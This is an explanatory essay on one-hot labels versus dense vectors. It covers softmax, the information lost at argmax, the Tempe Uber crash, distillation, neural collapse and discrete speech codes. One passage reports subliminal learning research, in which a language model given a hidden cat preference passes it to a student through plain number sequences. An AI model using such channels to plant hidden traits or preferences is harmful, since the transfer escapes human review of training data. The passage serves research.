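# One-hot class outputs and dense vectors: what each can hold and what later reasoning can do with it

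## One-hot vectors, class scores and dense vectors

In machine learning, a one-hot vector is a list of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The position of the 1 identifies one item from a fixed list. If the list is cat, chicken, dog, then (0, 1, 0) means chicken. A dense vector, or embedding, is a list of real numbers, most of them nonzero. Its meaning lies in the whole vector's direction and its distance from other vectors, and no single entry need mean anything. The number of entries in a vector is its number of dimensions.

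Neural networks use both kinds. An image classifier or a language model computes almost entirely with dense vectors, then very often outputs one item from a list, such as a class or a word. The next step may receive only that item.

Classes are encoded as one-hot vectors because numbering them would impose an arbitrary order and spacing. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of an online shop that sorts photos into ten kinds of clothing, numbered from T-shirt (1) to ankle boot (10). A program that predicts the number could output 5.5, halfway between coat (5) and sandal (6). Squared error would also penalise mistaking a T-shirt for an ankle boot 81 times as heavily as mistaking it for trousers, only because of the order of the list.

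### One picture through a classifier

To assign a small picture to one of the three classes above, the network passes the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The output of any layer is a vector that could serve as an embedding. Raschka's *Embeddings, Latent Space, and Representations* uses "embedding" for the output of the second-to-last layer, which is a common choice.

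Suppose the second-to-last layer produces the dense vector (2, 1, −1, 0.5) for this picture. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of entries instead of four. The last layer holds one weight vector for each class and computes that class's raw score, or logit, by taking the dot product of the weight vector and the dense vector, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Most networks also add a constant per class, which is zero here. If the weight vector for chicken is (0.6, 0.7, −0.1, 0.4), its logit is 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.2. With (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for cat and (0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6) for dog, the other two logits are 1.0 and 0.3.

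Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function makes them so. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Dive into Deep Learning uses the logits (1.0, 2.2, 0.3). Their exponentials are about 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable, and adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing. A little information has therefore already been lost, because the probabilities don't show whether the logits were all high or all low.

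The last step is argmax, which picks the class with the highest score and discards the other scores. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order as their logits, so a program that needs only the top class can skip softmax and compare the logits directly.

| Stage | Value for this picture |
|---|---|
| Hidden dense vector | (2, 1, −1, 0.5) |
| Logits | (1.0, 2.2, 0.3) |
| Probabilities after softmax | (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) |
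| One-hot vector after argmax | (0, 1, 0) |

A continuous path connects the bottom two rows. A program can divide the logits by a positive number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature close to zero pushes the probabilities towards (0, 1, 0), and a very high one flattens them towards a third each. The ranking of the classes stays the same at every temperature.

### Distance and similarity

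The one-hot vector for cat minus the one for chicken is (1, −1, 0), which has length √2. Any two different classes are this same distance apart, whether the list has three entries or fifty thousand, so cat is as far from dog as it is from chicken. The dot product of two different one-hot vectors is also always 0, because their 1s are in different positions. One-hot encoding is meant to treat all classes alike, which suits a set of names with no natural order, but it therefore can't represent how similar two classes are.

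Dense vectors can represent how similar two words are. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, trace the idea to 1957 work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, who gave each word three numbers, for how pleasant it is, how intense an emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. "Courageous" has the values (8.0, 5.5, 7.4), "music" (7.7, 5.6, 6.5) and "heartbreak" (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). The distance from "courageous" to "music" is about 0.95, and from "courageous" to "heartbreak" about 6.7. With one-hot vectors, every pair of these words would be √2 apart.

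Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The division matters because a plain dot product grows with the lengths of the vectors. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer". The counts are (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The counts for "information" are about twice as large overall, but the cosine between the two vectors is 0.996. "Cherry", with counts of (442, 8, 2), has a cosine of only 0.018 with "information".

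The word2vec family of algorithms learns short dense vectors from ordinary text, so nobody has to choose the dimensions by hand. In one set of 200-dimensional vectors, the words nearest to "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate".

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is in French" or "has feathers". In a dense vector, a feature's value often lies along a direction, called the feature direction, and the vector's dot product with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The last layer of the classifier computes dot products of this kind. The weight vector for chicken is a direction in the hidden space, and the chicken logit measures how far the picture's hidden vector extends along it.

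### From a one-hot vector to an embedding

Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row of the matrix. In Raschka's example of three colours, green is (0, 1, 0). If the matrix's rows are, say, (0.9, −0.2) for red, (0.1, 0.7) for green and (−0.4, 0.5) for blue, the multiplication adds zero times the red row, one times the green row and zero times the blue row, which gives the green row, (0.1, 0.7).

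Language models turn text into vectors in the same way. A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, numbered vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Transformers* gives the example "Thanks for all the", which becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model keeps an embedding matrix with one row per token, and it uses the rows with those numbers as its starting vectors. Multiplying each token's one-hot vector by the matrix would give the same rows, but programs fetch them directly to avoid multiplying by thousands of zeros. A token number and a one-hot vector over the vocabulary therefore carry the same information.

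A token's embedding row is the same wherever the token appears. The layers above it add information about the surrounding words, and by the last layer the vector is mostly about the next token. To get back to tokens, the model takes the dot product of this final dense vector with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, commonly the rows of the same embedding matrix. This gives one logit per token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the result is one discrete token, and the next round starts by looking up its row.

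The vector multiplied by the embedding matrix doesn't have to be one-hot. Multiplying the matrix by the probabilities (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) gives a weighted average of its three rows. When the rows are token embeddings and the weights are a model's next-token probabilities, that average is a soft token.

### Target, output or inner code

The phrase "one-hot" turns up in three different places in a system, and claims about one of them often slide into claims about another.

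As a training target, a one-hot vector encodes the correct class. If the picture shows a chicken, the target is (0, 1, 0). The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to chicken, which here is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the picture showed a dog instead, the error would be −log 0.10, or about 2.30. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the correct class's logit and lower the others. A network trained on one-hot targets can still learn to output intermediate probabilities. Dive into Deep Learning considers a photo so blurred that the garment has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt. Each such photo in the training data has a one-hot label, but the network minimises its expected error by giving 0.6 to shirt and 0.4 to T-shirt.

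When a system passes a one-hot vector to another stage, it applies argmax to the class probabilities and discards how confident it was. The next stage could use the full probabilities to weigh confidence against the consequences of a mistake, but it can't do this with (0, 1, 0), because probabilities of 0.69 and 0.99 for the second class both become 1.

A network uses a one-hot code internally if it represents each thing by turning one unit on and all the others off. The training labels and the form of the output don't determine whether it does this. The classifier above, for example, has one-hot targets and, after argmax, one-hot outputs, but it uses a dense vector internally.

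A sparse vector, meaning one with only a few nonzero entries, is not necessarily one-hot. If a classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each of three animals, a photo of a cat beside a dog can get (1, 0, 1), which is not one-hot because the entries do not exclude each other. A code is k-sparse if at most k features can be nonzero at once, and one-hot is the special case in which exactly one entry is nonzero and its value is always 1. Ten yes-or-no units allow 10 one-hot patterns, but 45 patterns with exactly two units on. The Wikipedia counts are also sparse, since the full vectors have tens of thousands of entries and most are zero.

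### Local and distributed representation

The contrast goes back to neural network research in the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) used the term local representation for a network with one unit per entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Their main argument was that distributed representations help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections apply to connections from the units all apes share, and the liking for onions remains associated with the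 units specific to chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalising. Hinton and colleagues also listed disadvantages of distributed representations. Overlap is harmful when items are unrelated, and it is hard to represent two items at once on the same units. The designer can also tell more easily what a network's parts stand for when each entity has its own unit.

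The researchers chose the patterns in that argument, but in a companion experiment the network learned its own. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Together they had 24 people and 104 facts, each made up of a person, a relationship and another person, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer). People were input as one-hot vectors, which carry no information about who is similar to whom, and the network had to represent them with only six units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one of the six units mainly separated English from Italian people, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family, although the input encoded none of these. The network got all four of the held-back facts right in one run and three in another. This is a tiny test, but each answer required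 picking the right people out of 24, so the results are unlikely to be luck.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, applied the distinction to learning algorithms in general. K-means clustering, for instance, represents each input by the nearest of a small number of cluster centres, which is a one-hot code. In a distributed code, several features can vary independently, and the number of inputs it can distinguish may grow exponentially with the number of active features. The older term "localist representation" is still in use. Krishna (2026) applies it in a university lecture to words treated as separate symbols and written as one-hot vectors.

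A vector can hold information that a simple readout cannot extract. Hinton and colleagues illustrated this with three-letter strings that start with w or l, continue with i or e, and end in g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" count as words. If each letter in each position has its own unit, every string produces a unique pattern. But a single decision unit that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold cannot separate the words from the non-words, whatever its weights. "Wig" and "leg" together use the same letters in the same positions as "weg" and "lig", so the two pairs must have equal totals. The two words therefore cannot both be above the threshold while "weg" and "lig" are both below it. Adding units for the combinations "wi" and "le" solves the problem.

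Three questions follow for any system that passes results from one stage to the next. How much information does the next stage miss when it receives only the label "chicken" instead of the probabilities or the hidden vector? How many features can a dense vector with a given number of dimensions hold? How many of those features can a later stage, or a person studying the network, recover?

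## What a single class label discards, and how the next stage suffers

In the worked example, the classifier assigned probabilities of 0.21 to cat, 0.69 to chicken and 0.10 to dog, and argmax reduced these to the label "chicken", which discards the runner-up, among other things. Suppose the next stage rules out chicken because nobody keeps chickens where the photo was taken. The probabilities would still show that cat is about twice as likely as dog, but the label alone gives no reason to prefer either.

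The label also leaves out the classifier's confidence. With three classes, the chosen class can have any probability from just over a third to 1, and with a thousand classes its probability can be barely above 0.001.

A single class label also discards how similar the classes are. If a classifier usually gives pictures of cats a higher probability for dog than for chicken, a later stage could use those probabilities to learn that cats look more like dogs than like chickens, which it couldn't learn from the labels alone.

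Finally, the label records only the kind of animal, not where the bird stands, how big it is or which way it faces. Some of this information is lost before argmax. A picture with the hidden vector (1, 1.7, −0.5, 0.9) would get the same three logits as the example, whose hidden vector was (2, 1, −1, 0.5), because the difference between the two vectors is at right angles to all three class weight vectors. If the direction of that difference encodes which way the bird faces, the last layer discards that information. Three logits can reflect at most three independent directions of the hidden vector, however many dimensions it has.

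A label from a list of three carries at most 1.6 bits of information, and one from a list of a thousand carries at most about 10. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-named concepts and bases its answer on those alone, also discards information when it passes on yes-or-no concepts instead of scores. A language model does the same when it samples one token.

The data-processing inequality, a rule from information theory, applies to such chains. If a stage computes its output from its input alone, the output can't contain more information about the original picture than the input did. No later stage can recover what an earlier one dropped unless it has another source, such as a second camera. The rule only limits how much information is available, though. A program that sorts photos into three folders needs only the label, and extra information doesn't help a stage that can't use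 it.

Argmax can also turn a small change in the logits into a large change in the output. Suppose the logits for chicken and cat are 1.01 and 1.00, with dog far behind. Chicken then has a probability of about 50.25% and cat 49.75%. If a slight change in the light lowers chicken's logit to 0.99, the two probabilities swap, a shift of half a percentage point each. But the one-hot vector changes from chicken, (0, 1, 0), to cat, (1, 0, 0), which is as large a change as the encoding allows. In video, an object near the boundary between two classes can change label from frame to frame even though it looks almost the same.

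### Acting on the label

The discarded information matters most when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a car's vision system gives an object ahead a probability of 0.45 for vehicle, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.15 for other. Failing to brake for a pedestrian has a loss of 100, and needlessly braking for anything else has a loss of 1. The expected loss from driving on is 0.40 × 100 = 40, and the expected loss from braking is 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, so the car should brake. But argmax gives the label "vehicle", and a planner that treats this label as certain drives on.

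If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/101, or about 1%. Yet the argmax can pick another class even when that probability is just under half.

The planner's designers could allow for wrong labels by checking how many of the objects labeled "vehicle" are really pedestrians. If the share is 2%, the planner should brake for every "vehicle", and if it is 0.5%, for none. Either way, it treats an object with a 40% chance of being a pedestrian like one with a 0.01% chance. A better fix is for the classifier to output "pedestrian" whenever the probability exceeds 1%. That label is enough for deciding whether to brake, as long as the harm from each kind of mistake stays fixed. But a stage that decides whether to sound the horn needs a different threshold because its mistakes do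 different harm, and it can't apply that threshold when it receives only the label and not the probability.

Errors also compound when a result depends on many labels. If ten labels are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With twenty labels, this falls to 36%. Real errors are rarely independent, so the actual figure for ten labels can be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 95%, if they are always wrong together.

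Passing on the probabilities lets a later stage correct some of these errors. Suppose a program reads a handwritten three-letter word that starts with c and ends with t, and gives the middle letter a probability of 0.55 of being o and 0.45 of being a. A later stage that receives only the label "o" reads the word as "cot". A stage that receives both probabilities can combine them with how common each word is. If "cat" is 50 times as common as "cot" in this kind of text, and the letter reader treats the two letters as equally common, the odds for "cat" are 0.45 × 50 to 0.55, a probability of about 98%.

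### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's recorded data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the last seconds before impact.

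The car's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as travelling along the lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

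| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
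| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at about 45 mph. Its sensors tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact until the collision, and her successive positions would have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions. Whenever a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software combined them with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

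Argmax alone doesn't explain this, because the positions were measured separately and no classifier had discarded them. The designers had made how the system used those measurements depend on the label, so when the label changed at a decision boundary, the system lost information unrelated to that boundary.

Several other things contributed. The software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their observed movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, because the company worried about false alarms and relied on the operator to step in. After that second, the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent the collision, so it only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while it was driving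 the car. The operator looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed the company's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Uber's engineers later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, though it still uses the label. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then the engineers had also added a goal for pedestrians who cross mid-block, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the positions.

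### What the discarded scores contain

In an influential 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed that a classifier's low scores carry knowledge. In their method, distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). They called these probabilities soft targets, as opposed to one-hot, or hard, targets. The teacher's probabilities reflect, for example, that a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to be mistaken for one than for a carrot.

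Hinton's team also gave an example with handwritten digits. One version of a 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ for 3 and 10⁻⁹ for 7, and another version the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so small that they barely affect the cross-entropy, and the student would learn little from them. The team therefore raised the temperature of both networks' softmax during distillation. At a temperature of 20, probabilities in the ratio 1 to 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ change to a ratio of about 1 to 0.50 to 0.35, and the student has to match all three.

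On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on hard targets, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised the last layer's bias for 3. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to 3 for images of other digits.

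In the much larger speech experiment, a network trained with hard targets on about 2,000 hours of English speech correctly identified 58.9% of short sound frames, choosing among 14,000 labels. With only 3% of the data, accuracy was 44.5% with hard targets and 57.0% with soft targets, so soft targets closed almost nine-tenths of the gap to the full-data result. The teacher had been trained on all the data, so the soft targets passed on information from the other 97% rather than extracting more from the 3% sample. Hard labels for the same frames did not carry that information.

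Even outputs that stand for no class can carry knowledge of the classes. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated their digit experiment 100 times. The network has thirteen outputs, one for each digit and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only on images of random noise, learning to match only the teacher's three unassigned outputs. On real digits, the students averaged 55.3% correct, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

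This works because all thirteen outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which also changes its three extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights can match those outputs by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way, which also improves its digit scores. At each training step, the direction that improves the match overlaps only slightly with the direction that improves digit classification. Kitkana and Arora measured an average cosine of 0.0075 between the two, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part of each step, the student matched the three outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%.

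The student has to start from the same weights as the teacher. In the version of the experiment that Li, Ying and colleagues ran for *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student reached 75% accuracy when it did and 9.5% when it didn't. So the extra outputs don't contain a description of the digits that any network could learn from. Another proposed explanation of subliminal learning is that the student learns a single fixed vector, which it adds to its hidden activity. This seems to hold for language models but not for the digit experiment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the digit student's accuracy stayed near chance when it could adjust only the constants added in each layer.

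Li and colleagues also tested a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave the teacher a hidden preference for cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the cat in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model. The student learned from discrete tokens, which each carry little information, but a large set of them can still pass on a preference that no reader would find in the text.

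### Dense vectors as class targets

The targets can also be dense vectors. Cavalin and Pinhanez (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advantages of Dense-Vector to One-Hot Encoding of Intent Classes*, studied programs that sort users' messages by intent, such as asking about a delivery. Such a program also has to recognise messages that fit none of its classes. This is awkward with softmax because the probabilities always sum to 1 across the known classes, even when none of them fits. Programs usually deal with this by rejecting a message if its highest probability is below a threshold.

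Cavalin and Pinhanez gave each class a random dense vector as its target rather than a one-hot one. The network outputs a vector, and the program chooses the class with the nearest target, or rejects the message if no target is near enough. Unlike one-hot targets, dense targets can form clusters and leave gaps of different shapes for messages that belong to no class. With two classes, they counted twelve ways the class regions and rejection regions can border each other under dense targets, but only two with softmax. The number of arrangements grows at least quadratically with the number of classes for dense targets, but only linearly for softmax.

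The paper compares the methods by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the program wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of messages. On three small datasets, the best dense targets had an equal error rate 23% to 28% lower than one-hot targets with softmax. On a larger dataset with 150 classes, it was 35% lower. The paper's introduction reports smaller reductions, of 8% to 21%.

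These figures overstate the advantage of dense targets. On the small datasets, each dense result is the best from 500 random sets of targets, while the one-hot method was trained only once. The comparison therefore shows that good dense targets exist, but not that a random set is likely to be good, and the researchers had no way to find good ones except by trying many. On the larger dataset, much of the gain came from using distances instead of softmax. One-hot targets also did much better there with distances, and the best dense targets beat that version by only 13%. Dense targets did little for messages that do fit a class, and on the larger dataset accuracy on those messages was slightly worse.

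### When the probabilities are wrong

Class probabilities are useful for decisions like braking only if they are roughly calibrated. If a classifier is calibrated, then about 70% of the objects to which it gives a probability of 0.7 for some class, for example, belong to that class. Suppose an overconfident network gives a pedestrian probability of 0.005 to each object in a group, and 4% of them are pedestrians. That probability is below the 1% threshold, so the planner drives on, with an average loss of 4 per object instead of the 0.96 it would have had by braking.

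Poor calibration is a good reason to check probabilities before relying on them, but it doesn't favour labels. A planner that treats the label "vehicle" as certain is in effect using a probability of 1, which is even more overconfident. Poorly calibrated scores often still rank cases correctly, and engineers can then compare them with actual outcomes on held-back data and rescale them, commonly by choosing a suitable softmax temperature. Another option is label smoothing, which softens the targets during training, for instance from (0, 1, 0) to (0.03, 0.93, 0.03). *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which label smoothing improved calibration.

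Neither remedy is guaranteed to work on unfamiliar inputs. If the held-out data include nobody pushing a bicycle across a dark road, good calibration on those data shows little about how the network will score such a person.

### When the hidden vector holds little more than the label

A classifier's last hidden layer can itself lose almost everything except the class, so passing on the hidden vector instead of the probabilities may not avoid the problem. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, covering three types of network and seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures. As training went on, the hidden vectors of all training pictures in a class moved towards the average for that class. The class averages also became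 equally distant from one another, and each class's weight vector in the last layer came to point in the same direction as its class average. They named this neural collapse.

If the collapse were complete, the hidden vector would carry no more information than a one-hot code. Subtracting the average of all the one-hot vectors from each of them gives equally spaced points around zero, and the collapsed class averages form the same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale. The vector's hundreds of nonzero entries would only identify one class out of a list, and would no longer show that cats look more like dogs than like chickens.

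*Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning* (Pereg, 2026) points out that if every picture of a chicken has the same hidden vector, any decoder must give the same output for all of them. It can't estimate the size of each bird, for example. The data-processing inequality applies here too, but the information is lost one layer earlier.

Real networks don't seem to collapse each class completely into a single point. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took a standard set of small photos in ten classes and merged the classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a network on the five merged labels until the usual measures indicated collapse into five points. Each point was actually two tight clusters, one for each original class, and these remained after 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers recovered the ten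 original classes with 93% accuracy on test photos, using an algorithm that finds clusters without labels and then a simple classifier. This was about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels. But aeroplanes and dogs look very different, so the result doesn't show that subtler details survive.

The extent of collapse also depends on the training. In the experiments in *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), ordinary cross-entropy training left considerable variation within each class, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also reports that collapse may not occur in standard training. Yang and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagree about new pictures. One found collapse only on training pictures, while the other also found it on test pictures and new classes.

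Even partial collapse can make hidden vectors less useful for a later task. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine ways of training the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Ordinary cross-entropy gave 77.0% accuracy. A variant that scores classes by cosine similarity gave 77.9% and drew the hidden vectors of each class closer together. They then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on each network's last hidden vectors to recognise car models. Accuracy was 60.3% with the ordinary network and 36.7% with the variant. Label smoothing, despite its benefits for calibration, also lowered accuracy on car models, to 54.8%.

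The training method made little difference to the layers before the last few. When the researchers retrained each whole network on cars, both reached 91.3%. A designer who wants a hidden vector for other purposes can therefore take it from an earlier layer, or keep training the network on the new task.

The damage also varied with the task. On breeds of cats and dogs, accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.1%, perhaps because ImageNet already has many dog breeds as separate classes. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network's hidden vectors after a single training step. Pictures from a new class form a tighter cluster the more they resemble the training classes. Two new classes are far apart if they resemble different training classes and close together if they resemble the same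 one. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are hard to tell apart. One training step is a drastic simplification, but experiments with ordinary networks mostly showed the same pattern. By this account, a classifier trained on cats, chickens and dogs should separate wolves from ducks, but it may confuse ducks with geese, and its hidden vectors would be of little use for telling two models of tractor apart.

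## Discrete and continuous inputs compared in speech models and learning agents

Discrete codes can keep much more detail than a label that names one of three animals and discards nearly everything else about a picture. A speech program can choose among 2,000 codes fifty times a second, and a game-playing agent can describe each video frame with 32 separate choices. To find out how much such codes still lose, researchers have connected the same encoder (the network that turns sound or pictures into dense vectors) to a later model, once through codes and once directly.

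### How a program turns vectors into codes

Vector quantisation replaces each dense vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. K-means clustering is a simple way to build the codebook. The algorithm starts with K guessed centres and assigns every vector in a sample to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. Suppose there are three centres, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The vector (3.2, 0.9) is closest to the second, so the program outputs the index 2. The vector (4.5, −0.3) also gets index 2, so the next stage receives the same input for both. The index is a discrete token, and the next stage usually starts by looking up a learned embedding for it.

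A network can also learn the codebook together with the encoder. In a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), the encoder compresses a picture into a few vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and a second network reconstructs the picture from those entries. The replacement step makes the encoder hard to train, because a tiny change in its output usually leaves the chosen entry the same and so provides no information about how to adjust the weights. The usual workaround is to calculate the adjustments as if this step had left the vectors unchanged.

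Finite scalar quantisation squeezes each number into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few evenly spaced levels, so it needs no learned codebook. With five levels for one number and three for another, the pair has 15 possible codes.

### Six speech tasks

HuBERT and WavLM are speech encoders trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Their large versions output a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) connected both encoders to two language models, Qwen1.5 (half a billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion), and trained the combinations on six tasks.

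For the discrete version, they clustered the encoder's final-layer vectors into 2,000 codes and replaced each vector with its index. They then merged runs of the same code and gave frequent sequences of codes a token of their own, which made a vocabulary of 6,000. For the continuous version, they joined neighbouring vectors in pairs and used a single linear layer to fit them to the language model's input size. With WavLM and Llama 3.1, the results were:

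| Task | Measure | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intent | Accuracy | 66.96% | 85.57% |
| Speaker's emotion | Accuracy | 36.12% | 65.87% |
| Transcribing clean audiobooks | Word error rate | 2.96% | 1.65% |
| Transcribing noisy recordings | Word error rate | 9.13% | 5.43% |
| Translating English to German | BLEU score (higher is better) | 26.87 | 37.20 |
| Spotting keywords | Accuracy | 97.92% | 97.34% |
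| Recognising phonemes | Phoneme error rate | 7.02% | 10.44% |

The codes did better at recognising phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words, with both encoders and both language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that this task is easier to learn with codes because they line up with phonemes. Emotion depends much more on pitch, loudness and timing, which can vary while the phoneme stays the same. Merging repeated codes also removes some information about how long each sound lasted.

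These two results suggest that codes help when they match the units a task needs, and hurt when the task needs something the codebook left out. The intent result fits this pattern less well. A speaker's intent depends mostly on the words, and the codes are good enough for fairly accurate transcription, yet they trailed by almost 19 points on intent.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the language model had not learned to recognise speech sounds well enough from the codes. They tested this with HuBERT and the smaller language model, training the language model to transcribe the recordings before training it on intent. Accuracy rose from 57.04% to 66.36% with codes, and from 76.84% to 81.15% with continuous vectors. The gap shrank from about 20 points to 15, so at least part of it came from how well the model could use the codes rather than from what they contained.

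The researchers also conclude that the gap tends to grow with a larger language model. With WavLM, the gap grew from 21 to 30 points for emotion but shrank from 21 to 19 for intent.

Training on discrete codes took 21% to 27% as long as training on continuous vectors. The discrete versions needed four or five passes through the data instead of 10 to 15, and their shorter sequences made each pass faster.

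### Stored bits and information

The continuous version stores 25 vectors per second, each with 1,024 32-bit numbers, or 819,200 bits per second. Wang and colleagues count 13 bits for each discrete code at 50 codes per second, or 650 bits per second before any merging. The continuous version therefore takes about 1,260 times as much storage.

The researchers warn that this 99.9% reduction in stored bits is not a 99.9% loss of information. Storing every vector twice would double the bits without adding information. Real vectors have subtler redundancy, since some entries are partly predictable from others, and the last digits of a 32-bit number may be little more than noise.

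For codes, the number of stored bits does set an upper limit on the information, though the actual amount is lower if some codes are much more common than others. In one large collection of speech, the rarest 20% of the tokens made up only 5% of all occurrences. But even an exact measure of information wouldn't show whether a code keeps what a particular task needs. Wang and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for recognizing keywords but not for recognizing emotion.

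### Softer codes and tuned codes

Some of the loss comes from having to choose between neighbouring codes. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference*, trained speech recognisers on ordinary codes but softened the codes at test time. They converted the distances from each frame's vector to every centre into probabilities with a softmax, then used these to take a weighted average of the codes' embeddings. The result resembles a soft token, but its weights come from distances rather than next-token predictions.

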